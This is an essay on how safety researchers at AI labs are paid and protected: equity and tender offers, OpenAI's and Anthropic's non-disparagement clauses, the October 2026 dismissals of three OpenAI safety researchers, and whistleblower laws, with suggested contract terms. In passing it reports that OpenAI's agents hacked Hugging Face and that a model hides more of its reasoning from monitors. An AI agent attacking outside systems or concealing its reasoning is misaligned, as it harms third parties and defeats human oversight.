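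Labs have also made it easier for employees to sell vested shares. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reported that the company lowered the service requirement to 12 months for an offer planned in February 2026. OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from its employees that August, according to Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026).

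Anthropic's employees gained another way to sell their shares when the company listed in November 2026. They could sell 10% on the first day and another 35% after the company's first results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many employees must wait 60 days between setting up a plan and selling. This helps a safety researcher because she can't easily sell just before publishing bad news, and nobody can reasonably accuse her of doing so.

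### Whether people who judge a model's safety should own the lab's shares

These sums have led to public argument about equity. When a new Anthropic employee, hired to work on the character of the company's model Claude, said he expected to accept equity, a critic asked why he was comfortable with that. The critic thought it a basic precaution that anyone who judges whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. Similarly, American accountants may not own shares in companies they audit.

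The new employee agreed that the conflict was real, but he also valued having money to donate, support his family and fund his own projects. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, and to reconsider the equity as he learned more about the job. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't check it, and it depends on him noticing if his judgement changes.

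Another Anthropic employee said that equity hardly affected his decisions. He had never noticed himself thinking about it when he argued for something that would cost the company money, and he thought friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a prestigious job distorted people's judgement far more. A commenter replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. This is a good objection to his introspective evidence, but his point about colleagues is harder to dismiss, and it fits the finding that loyalty discourages whistleblowing.

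Participants also disagreed about whether equity makes a safety researcher more credible. The public can more easily trust a researcher without shares, but one who owns shares may be more persuasive inside the lab because she can tell colleagues that a delay would cost her money too. Public trust seems more important for a published safety assessment, because colleagues can examine the evidence behind it and most readers can't.

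The main practical objection to a ban is that low pay would drive out able people. If a lab paid its safety staff only their salaries, a researcher with the average pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary would lose two-thirds of her income. Committed people might stay, but less committed people could easily move to a team that makes models more powerful. The safety team might then be more independent but worse at finding faults. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a job dealing with AI risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The job would probably attract fewer strong candidates without the equity.

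However, this is an objection to low pay, not to paying people in something other than shares. A lab could give safety staff cash worth as much as their colleagues' equity. Anthropic already accepts a version of this principle for the trust that elects most of its directors, and its share prospectus describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The prospectus also provides for a class of employee shares that carry votes on a few matters but no right to money, so a lab can give staff a say without giving them a stake in its valuation.

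The case for banning equity is strongest for the few people who sign off on a model's safety, because their judgement can decide whether it launches. The case is weaker for a junior researcher whose work others will check. Some contracts for outside evaluators already ban equity.

### Changing the terms

A safety researcher could ask for terms like these, where the figures are only illustrative:

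> The researcher's bonus will not depend on a launch date, revenue or the result of a safety test. A committee with no members from product or sales will set the bonus. The researcher may take any part of a new equity grant as cash of equal value on the same dates. If the lab dismisses her for any reason except serious misconduct, the next 12 months of her equity or deferred cash will vest at once. She may sell in every tender offer on the same terms as other staff, including after she leaves.

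Banning launch targets costs the lab little, but a product manager may object that a safety team with no stake in the launch can delay it forever. The lab can instead set a deadline for finishing the tests and pay the same bonus for meeting it whether the model passes or fails. As the multitask model predicts, this bonus could still draw effort away from scrutiny that the lab doesn't measure, so it should make up only a small part of a researcher's pay.

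Having a committee outside the product line set a safety researcher's bonus removes the most obvious pressure on it. European banking rules similarly require banks to pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business units they oversee. But the committee will know less about the researcher's work than her manager does, and may simply adopt the manager's opinion. So she should be able to send the committee her own account of her work, and its members should include someone who can judge the research.

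The table below shows how three changes to equity would affect the researcher who expected to lose $490,000. It assumes her unvested equity has 24 months left to vest and that she invests the proceeds of any sale in something unrelated to the lab.

| Change | Expected loss on vested equity | Expected loss on unvested pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $290,000 | $490,000 |
| She sells three-quarters of her vested shares | $50,000 | $290,000 | $340,000 |
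| Deferred cash replaces her unvested equity | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| The next 12 months of equity vest if the lab dismisses her | $200,000 | $195,000 | $395,000 |
| All three | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

Selling helps her most in this example because the valuation falls by 5%. If it fell by less, early vesting would help her more. But selling can be expensive if the lab does well. Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026 paid $25.91 a share, and seven months later the company listed at $83. An employee who sold $1 million of shares in April gave up $2.2 million in gains, before tax. Few people would give up that much just to look impartial, and a lab that required employees to sell might have to pay them more.

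Deferred cash has the same drawback for the researcher, who gives up any rise in the share price. It also uses money that a young lab may need for computing. Cash grants have a precedent at Tesla, which decided to make them the default for many employees, according to The Information's *Tesla Makes Cash, Not Stock, the Default for Many Employees’ Compensation Awards*. But cash that vests over several years still gives the lab power over a researcher it can dismiss, so deferred cash works best with early vesting.

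Early vesting makes it expensive for the lab to dismiss a researcher, even for poor performance. Limiting it to 12 months reduces that cost. The lab could also avoid paying by calling an ordinary disagreement serious misconduct, so the contract should define serious misconduct and let someone outside the lab settle disputes about it.

A researcher who promises her shares to a charity gives up the personal gain but may still have a conflict of interest, because she may want the shares to be worth as much as possible when the charity gets them. Anthropic matches some employees' donations, and one employee said that early staff could have theirs matched three to one, on up to half their equity. If the match is also in shares, a 5% fall on $1 million of pledged shares costs the charity $200,000 instead of $50,000. Donating reduces the conflict more if the charity receives the shares now and sells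 them immediately. A pledge to donate later is also easier to break. The Anthropic founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth are non-binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

The right to join tender offers matters most at a lab that has not listed its shares. Without this right, the lab can leave a critic unable to sell her vested equity for years, even though she still owns it. OpenAI's past threat to former employees' vested equity shows why the right should continue after she leaves. The lab can't promise that investors will always want to buy, so the clause guarantees her only the same treatment as her colleagues. The clause works only if she can take part without a manager's approval.

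A lab could pay researchers for finding faults. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that financial incentives help to explain when employees reveal fraud. But a bonus large enough to cover a $490,000 loss would tempt researchers to exaggerate small faults, split one fault into several reports or save findings for the next bonus period. Even after all three changes in the table, the researcher's expected loss is three times the $50,000 bonus. A modest bonus may still show that the lab wants bad news, if people who did not build the model decide which faults count.

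A lab could also tie pay to compliance with its own safety rules. This makes the most sense for executives, who control the budgets and deadlines that lead people to break those rules. But if everyone's bonus depends on a clean report, employees have a reason to hide violations from the reviewer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship by employees as a risk of outside reviews even without such a bonus. A lab can reduce the risk by cutting executives' bonuses for violations they concealed or failed to fix, but not for those they reported promptly.

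## Limiting confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses

A researcher can have secure pay and still be unable to report a concealed violation, because she agreed to stay silent when she joined or left the lab. A confidentiality agreement covers only specified information, but a non-disparagement clause bars her from criticising the company, even if everything she says is already public.

### One criticism under both promises

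Suppose a researcher leaves her lab and wants to say that it launched a chatbot before finishing tests of whether the chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. Whether she may say so depends on what she bases the claim on.

| Basis for the statement | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the lab's own published report | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Only her opinion that the lab was hasty | Allows it | Forbids it |
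| Internal emails about the tests | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| The same emails, but she thinks the lab was right to launch | Forbids it | Probably allows it |

Removing the non-disparagement clause lets her cite the published report and give her opinion, but not use the emails. Such emails are often what the public most needs, since a lab has little reason to publish evidence against itself. Non-disparagement clauses do the most harm to people who leave for jobs in policy or model evaluation, where the work can include judging a former employer's published claims.

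### OpenAI's exit papers

From 2019, OpenAI's paperwork required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity. The phrase normally means a waiver of legal claims, so new employees had little reason to worry. But the document also contained a confidentiality agreement and a ban on criticism. Vox's first report, from 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024), revealed that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

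Vox published more of the papers five days later. In two cases OpenAI had given the employee seven days to sign. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative repeated the deadline. When another employee asked for two more weeks, the company replied that not signing "could impact your equity". California requires employers to allow at least five business days for consulting a lawyer about a separation agreement. The seven-day deadline may therefore have been legal, but it was very short for a lifelong promise with millions of dollars at stake.

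One former employee turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned him that he could not take part in future tender offers, which would have left him almost no way to sell it. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity let OpenAI decide who could join a tender offer. They also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

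Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, about $2 million of equity was at stake, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI but was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. But Vox found his signature on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Jason Kwon's on a letter that stated the 60-day rule. Altman's signature shows that he had a chance to find out a year earlier, but it doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents that they haven't read closely.

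OpenAI then promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause also bound the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. In a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that the company did not expect that to change.

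Outsiders found the release hard to check because the clause had been secret. One former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticizing OpenAI but not the ban on disclosing that such a ban existed, and had to ask the company for permission to say that anything had changed. Volunteers who compiled a list of former staff estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and at first found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. The Vox reporter was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone, because all of the half a dozen or so former employees she had interviewed beforehand later told her they had been released. Her evidence seems better than the count of public confirmations, since most people had little reason to announce their release.

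A court might never have enforced the agreement. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post, argues that contract law generally does not let one side add surprise terms without offering something new in return, and OpenAI had offered only equity that employees had already earned. The post, written by someone who had not seen the contracts, warns that California law might differ. But even a 10% chance of losing $2 million of equity, plus legal fees, could deter someone who would probably win in court.

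In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to seek its permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. US Senator Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had requested such permission since 2023. The SEC does not usually confirm its investigations, so outsiders can't tell how far the complaint went.

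### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement clauses too. Nanda disclosed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed one for a cash payment when he left the company in mid-2022 after six months. Neither side could make a "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even true criticism could break the agreement. Both also had to keep the agreement's existence secret. Nanda could still report crimes and regulatory breaches, and make the disclosures that British employment law protects.

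These terms put less pressure on Nanda than OpenAI's put on its staff. Anthropic offered him new money and did not threaten anything he had already earned. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement. But Nanda later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered walking away without the payment.

Anthropic released him when he asked. He then wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company, though he worried that it was too willing to build more powerful models and so worsen the race between labs. The secrecy had hurt Anthropic too, because readers who learn that a lab uses secret clauses have good reason to discount a former employee's praise.

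In the same online discussion, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The co-founder wrote that Anthropic had started removing these terms in June 2024 and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The co-founder also said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but Nanda replied that his had explicitly forbidden it.

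### What the two labs promise in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its public rules for managing severe risks, now includes a promise not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

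The promise's scope depends on what counts as a safety concern. A complaint about weak testing surely counts, but Anthropic could dispute whether criticism of its lobbying on AI laws does. The promise also doesn't narrow the confidentiality agreement. Because the promise is a company policy, Anthropic's board can change it without asking the researcher. Anthropic revised the policy twice in April 2026, though its summaries of the changes show no revision to this promise.

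OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns (OpenAI, 2026) allows staff to report to an outside authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. But it treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. The policy does not mention non-disparagement, so people who leave must rely on the company's 2024 promise. In the European Union, the law may protect staff who go public, but only in limited circumstances, for example if they reported a danger and nobody acted in time.

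The rules on documents also matter, because a regulator may do little with a report that has no evidence. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) explicitly allowed staff to give documents to government bodies. The 2026 version allows them to report concerns but counts taking documents out of the company's systems as theft "unless protected by law". A researcher would probably need a lawyer to tell her whether she may copy the test results that support her report.

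### What keeps former staff quiet

One former OpenAI researcher, who went on to evaluate AI models, said that in her experience confidentiality agreements and informal pressure from the lab restrained people more than non-disparagement agreements did. The lab could become less keen on joint research, apply secrecy rules more strictly to a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends inside. She had signed the exit agreement but assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She added that many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners.

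In June 2024, after OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause, 11 of its current and former employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risks, but they gave few details. Readers could not tell whether the signatories were honoring their confidentiality agreements or had little more to tell.

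All this evidence comes from people who spoke. It leaves out anyone whom a non-disparagement clause frightened into complete silence, so it may understate the effect of those clauses.

Non-disclosure agreements also affect people who never signed one, such as job applicants who can't learn what a lab is like. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied this effect in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, using laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. They compared how Glassdoor reviews of employers changed in those states and in other states. Where the laws applied, workers gave their employers lower ratings, and those who left negative reviews concealed less about themselves.

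This suggests that broad agreements had made some employers look better than they were. It also suggests that workers had been keeping quiet about more than trade secrets, since the laws still protected those. But the study covers ordinary workplaces and anonymous reviews. A safety researcher who describes a flaw that only five people knew about can't rely on anonymity, so a similar law might change her behaviour less.

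### Laws that override a promise of silence

Some American laws already limit what a confidentiality agreement can do. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that told witnesses in internal investigations to get permission from KBR's lawyers before discussing the investigations. The form's wording alone was enough for the fine, since the SEC knew of nobody it had kept from reporting. The SEC has also enforced the rule against privately held companies.

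The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The official must work for federal, state or local government in the United States, so a report to the UK's AI Security Institute would not qualify. Employers must mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality contract, or they lose the right to claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

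Both rules are of little use when a lab does something dangerous but legal. Suppose a lab's tests suggest a 2% chance that its new model will help someone build a weapon, and the executives launch it anyway. A researcher could take the evidence to the SEC if the executives had told investors that the tests found nothing. But if they told investors the truth, they may have broken no law, and neither rule would protect her. Some newer anti-retaliation statutes cover certain dangers even when no one has broken the law, but a contract can cover more.

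### The case for secrecy

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and points out that its technology has implications for national security. This is a serious argument, because a rival or a hostile government could save years of work with a stolen training method. Some critics of the labs want even stricter secrecy about how to make models more powerful, because they fear that sharing such methods speeds up a dangerous race.

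Secrecy can also help safety research. If a lab expects its researchers to publish whatever they see, it may stop showing them its unreleased models, and they would then have less to report even though they were free to speak.

These arguments support keeping particular facts secret, but not banning criticism that uses public facts. Companies have other reasons to want such a ban. Dismissals can be bitter, and a company often can't answer a former employee's accusations without exposing private information about other staff or inviting a lawsuit. Many standard severance templates therefore include non-disparagement clauses, and companies see the former employee's silence as part of what they pay for.

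Paying someone not to criticize a company may be fair in a dispute over a sales manager's bonus, but it is harder to defend for a safety researcher, because the public depends on her judgement and gets nothing from the payment. Defamation law already gives the lab a remedy against damaging falsehoods, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds protection from true statements and honest opinions.

### A narrower clause

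A researcher could ask for a clause like this, in which the periods are only illustrative:

> The researcher will keep secret (a) model weights, source code and unpublished training methods, (b) unannounced products and financial plans, (c) personal data, and (d) details that would weaken security or materially help someone to cause serious harm. After she leaves the lab, this duty lasts five years for (a), one year for (b), and indefinitely for (c) and (d). She may give any information in confidence to her lawyer, to a member of the lab's board, or to a public body listed in the annex, whether or not she suspects a breach of the law. Nothing in this or any later agreement stops her from criticising the lab or describing a risk in public, if she leaves out anything she must still keep secret. She may show this clause to anyone. The lab will not make earned pay, vested equity or the right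 to sell that equity depend on any promise of silence.

Under this clause, the researcher could say that the lab launched its chatbot before finishing the tests on dependence, and could rely on the internal emails for the dates. She still could not publish a user's conversations or explain how the lab trained the model.

When the clause defines categories of confidential information, the lab has to show that a fact fits one of them, as with the closed list in the publication clause. Missed deadlines and ignored warnings don't fit any of them. Some important facts will still fall under (b), such as a dangerous ability in a model that the lab has not announced. The researcher could not make that public at once, but she could take it to a director or a listed public body.

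A lab's lawyers may object to end dates on confidentiality duties, because letting a duty lapse could weaken the claim that an old training method is still a trade secret. The contract could let the lab extend the duty for specific methods if it names them in writing when the researcher leaves. Having to name them should discourage the lab from extending the duty for every method.

The exception for public bodies goes further than the Defend Trade Secrets Act, because it covers dangers that break no law and can include foreign institutions. The lab could reasonably refuse to list a foreign body that cannot keep the information confidential. The lab can more easily agree to let a researcher speak to a director, since directors already owe duties to the company, but this achieves little if she can reach only directors who work for the chief executive.

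The clause permits all criticism, not only criticism about risk. A narrower exception, like Anthropic's, would leave the researcher to guess whether a lab would accept that a complaint about lobbying or working conditions was about safety. If the lab insists on the narrower version, the contract could at least state that a criticism is presumed to concern risk unless the lab proves otherwise.

If the researcher can reveal the clause, readers can judge what her silence means. Her colleagues can also compare their terms and notice if the lab has asked one of them for more. The ban on using earned pay as leverage covers the right to sell equity because otherwise a lab could make OpenAI's second threat. A lab can still offer new money for silence, as Anthropic did with Nanda, but the researcher can refuse without losing anything she already has.

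The researcher should also check the damages for a breach. Under OpenAI's exit agreement, a careless blog post could in theory have cost its author more than they owned. Capping damages for accidental disclosures at, say, six months' salary would let her take part in public debate without risking her home. The lab could keep its full legal remedies against anyone who deliberately sells its secrets.

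## Protecting researchers who raise concerns from dismissal

The right to criticise a lab is much less useful to a researcher if the lab can dismiss her the next day. In most of the United States it can, because employment is normally "at will", meaning that either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none. Montana is the only state that generally requires employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone after a probation period.

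American law forbids firing someone for certain reasons, such as race. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, an employer may not punish an employee for telling a manager or a government agency about something she reasonably believes is illegal. But an at-will employer doesn't have to say why it fired her, so she may have to sue to find out.

To dismiss an employee, a British employer needs a fair reason, such as misconduct, poor performance or redundancy, and must follow a fair procedure. Employees ordinarily get this protection after two years, which falls to six months in January 2027. Whistleblowers have separate protection from their first day, which covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. If a whistleblower applies within seven days of being dismissed and seems likely to win, a tribunal can order the employer to keep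 paying her until the full hearing.

The European Union has no single rule on dismissal, but most member states require a reason. In Germany, an employer with more than ten staff must usually justify dismissing anyone who has worked there for six months. Two researchers on the same team can therefore have very different protection from dismissal if one works in San Francisco and the other in London or Munich.

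### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had been working with people outside the company. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

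Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

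Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a way to notice misbehaviour. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his own version with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

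The researchers gave different explanations for their dismissals. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.

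Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees, says she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it. It also says that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has since said it had no problem with the access itself, so it presumably objected to something else, but it has not said what.

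All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed the full statement, in which OpenAI also said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

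The three former employees say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. A likely reason is that one could become evidence in a lawsuit, and an at-will employer has little to gain from providing it. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or the former employees' private affairs, but that would explain only its public silence.

OpenAI had given Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, a more specific reason when it dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Aschenbrenner believes the alleged leak was a pretext and that OpenAI really dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. Because he knew which act OpenAI objected to, he could argue publicly that it was trivial.

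The October dismissals reportedly frightened other staff. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang feared employees would not tell auditors what was really happening. These are second-hand accounts from people in a dispute with the company. thezvi noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented, but they might keep quiet about a colleague's dismissal even if they were not afraid.

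The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November.

Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They sent 11 sets of questions, asking among other things what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

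ITPro reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The suit may reveal more about how OpenAI treats internal warnings. But neither OpenAI nor the three researchers have published evidence that settles why it dismissed them.

### One report under five laws

A lab can legally break its own safety promises. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4 Omni into a week to meet a launch date. Employees had objected to the schedule, and the rush undermined a voluntary pledge to the White House, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI denied cutting corners.

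Suppose a researcher tells her manager and a government agency that her lab released a model before finishing the tests its own safety policy required. No law required those tests. The lab then dismisses her.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Does it protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Only if the release created such a danger |
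| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, or acts that defeat its purpose | Only if the release did one of these |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Nobody specifically, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and contractors | Under the labour law, illegal acts or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Only if the release created such a danger |
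| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Not yet. If Congress passes it, only if there was such a danger |
| British whistleblowing law | Employees and many other workers | Illegal acts, or danger to anyone's health or safety | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the release endangered someone |

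SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. British law has no such threshold. Skipping tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons might qualify under SB 53, but skipping tests of whether a chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it almost certainly would not, even if the chatbot harmed thousands of people one at a time.

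However, some breaches of a lab's own safety policy are now illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the missing tests were part of that framework, the release was illegal and the law protects the researcher's report. New York's act will impose a similar duty. The test case therefore applies mainly to promises outside the framework, such as internal launch rules or policies on less extreme harms. A lab that wants to avoid liability has a reason to keep its framework short and put its stricter promises elsewhere.

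The AI Act has a similar effect in Europe. It requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Breaking an internal policy could be evidence that a company breached this duty, but it is not automatically a breach. A researcher employed by an American lab in California would probably struggle to challenge her dismissal under European law.

When one of these laws applies, it makes the researcher's case easier to prove. Under SB 53, once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The EU directive presumes that a dismissal after a report was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The federal bill would allow a court to reinstate her and award double her lost pay, and would stop labs from forcing such disputes into private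 arbitration.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named both whistleblower protections and outside evaluations as ways to make labs more transparent. It was written at the governor's request three months before he signed SB 53, but that law does little to protect researchers who take concerns to outside evaluators. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not to private evaluators such as METR. So even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to METR, those conversations would probably not count as protected reports, though warnings he gave to managers might.

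### What happens to people who report

Employees expose a lot of wrongdoing and often face retaliation for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees the study could name, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

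Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. The gap is large, though health care differs from those industries in other ways too.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, randomly sampled from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers or others retaliated in at least 17 of the cases and possibly 20. Careers suffered in at least 13, and four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged over 40% of the whistleblowers before they reported.

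The sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often whistleblowers in general suffer. It leaves out people who report a minor breach and get it fixed quietly, as well as people who lose their jobs and achieve nothing. Both studies also rely partly on what whistleblowers say about their employers.

Half of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported to someone inside their organisation, but over 80% of final reports went to someone outside it. A contract clause would therefore need to protect both internal reports, where many people start, and reports to regulators, which people may turn to when their managers ignore them.

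Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay 10% to 30% of any penalty that follows from a report. This would not help in the test case, because a breach of a lab's own policy carries no penalty. A breach of SB 53 does, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so the reward would be at most $300,000. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee. Keeping her job and equity probably matters more to a well-paid researcher than a reward of that size.

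### A clause on dismissal and reporting

A researcher could ask for the following terms, with illustrative time limits:

> The lab may dismiss the researcher only for (a) serious misconduct, as the annex defines it, (b) poor work that continues for 60 days after a written warning, or (c) the closure of her post for business reasons. The lab will first give her written reasons that identify the act, the date and any rule she broke, and ten days to reply. If she has reported a safety concern in the past 12 months, the lab may dismiss her only if a reviewer both sides named in advance finds that the lab would have dismissed her even without the report. The reviewer will decide within 30 days of her reply. Until then, her pay and vesting will continue, but the lab may suspend her access to its systems. She may report any breach of the lab's safety policies to the outside recipient named in the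 annex, even if the lab broke no law. She may discuss her work with any evaluator the lab has appointed, except on subjects the lab has excluded in writing.

In the test case, if the lab had not warned the researcher about poor work before she reported the missing tests, it would have to wait 60 days and then convince the reviewer before it could dismiss her for poor work. It might try closing her post instead, since labs often reorganise their safety teams. The contract could make this harder by treating the closure as a dismissal without cause if the lab hires someone for similar work within a year.

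The requirement for written reasons would have changed the October dispute most. OpenAI would have had to identify which message or document broke which rule, and the researchers could have responded before losing their jobs. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it. If so, OpenAI might have struggled to name a written rule he had broken. If he had clearly broken one, the reviewer could have confirmed it without publishing any secrets.

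The reviewer must be outside the researcher's reporting line. A human resources manager who answers to the chief executive doesn't qualify if the report was about a launch the chief executive approved. A retired judge or an experienced employment arbitrator could do the job, with a technical adviser to help decide whether a document contained secrets.

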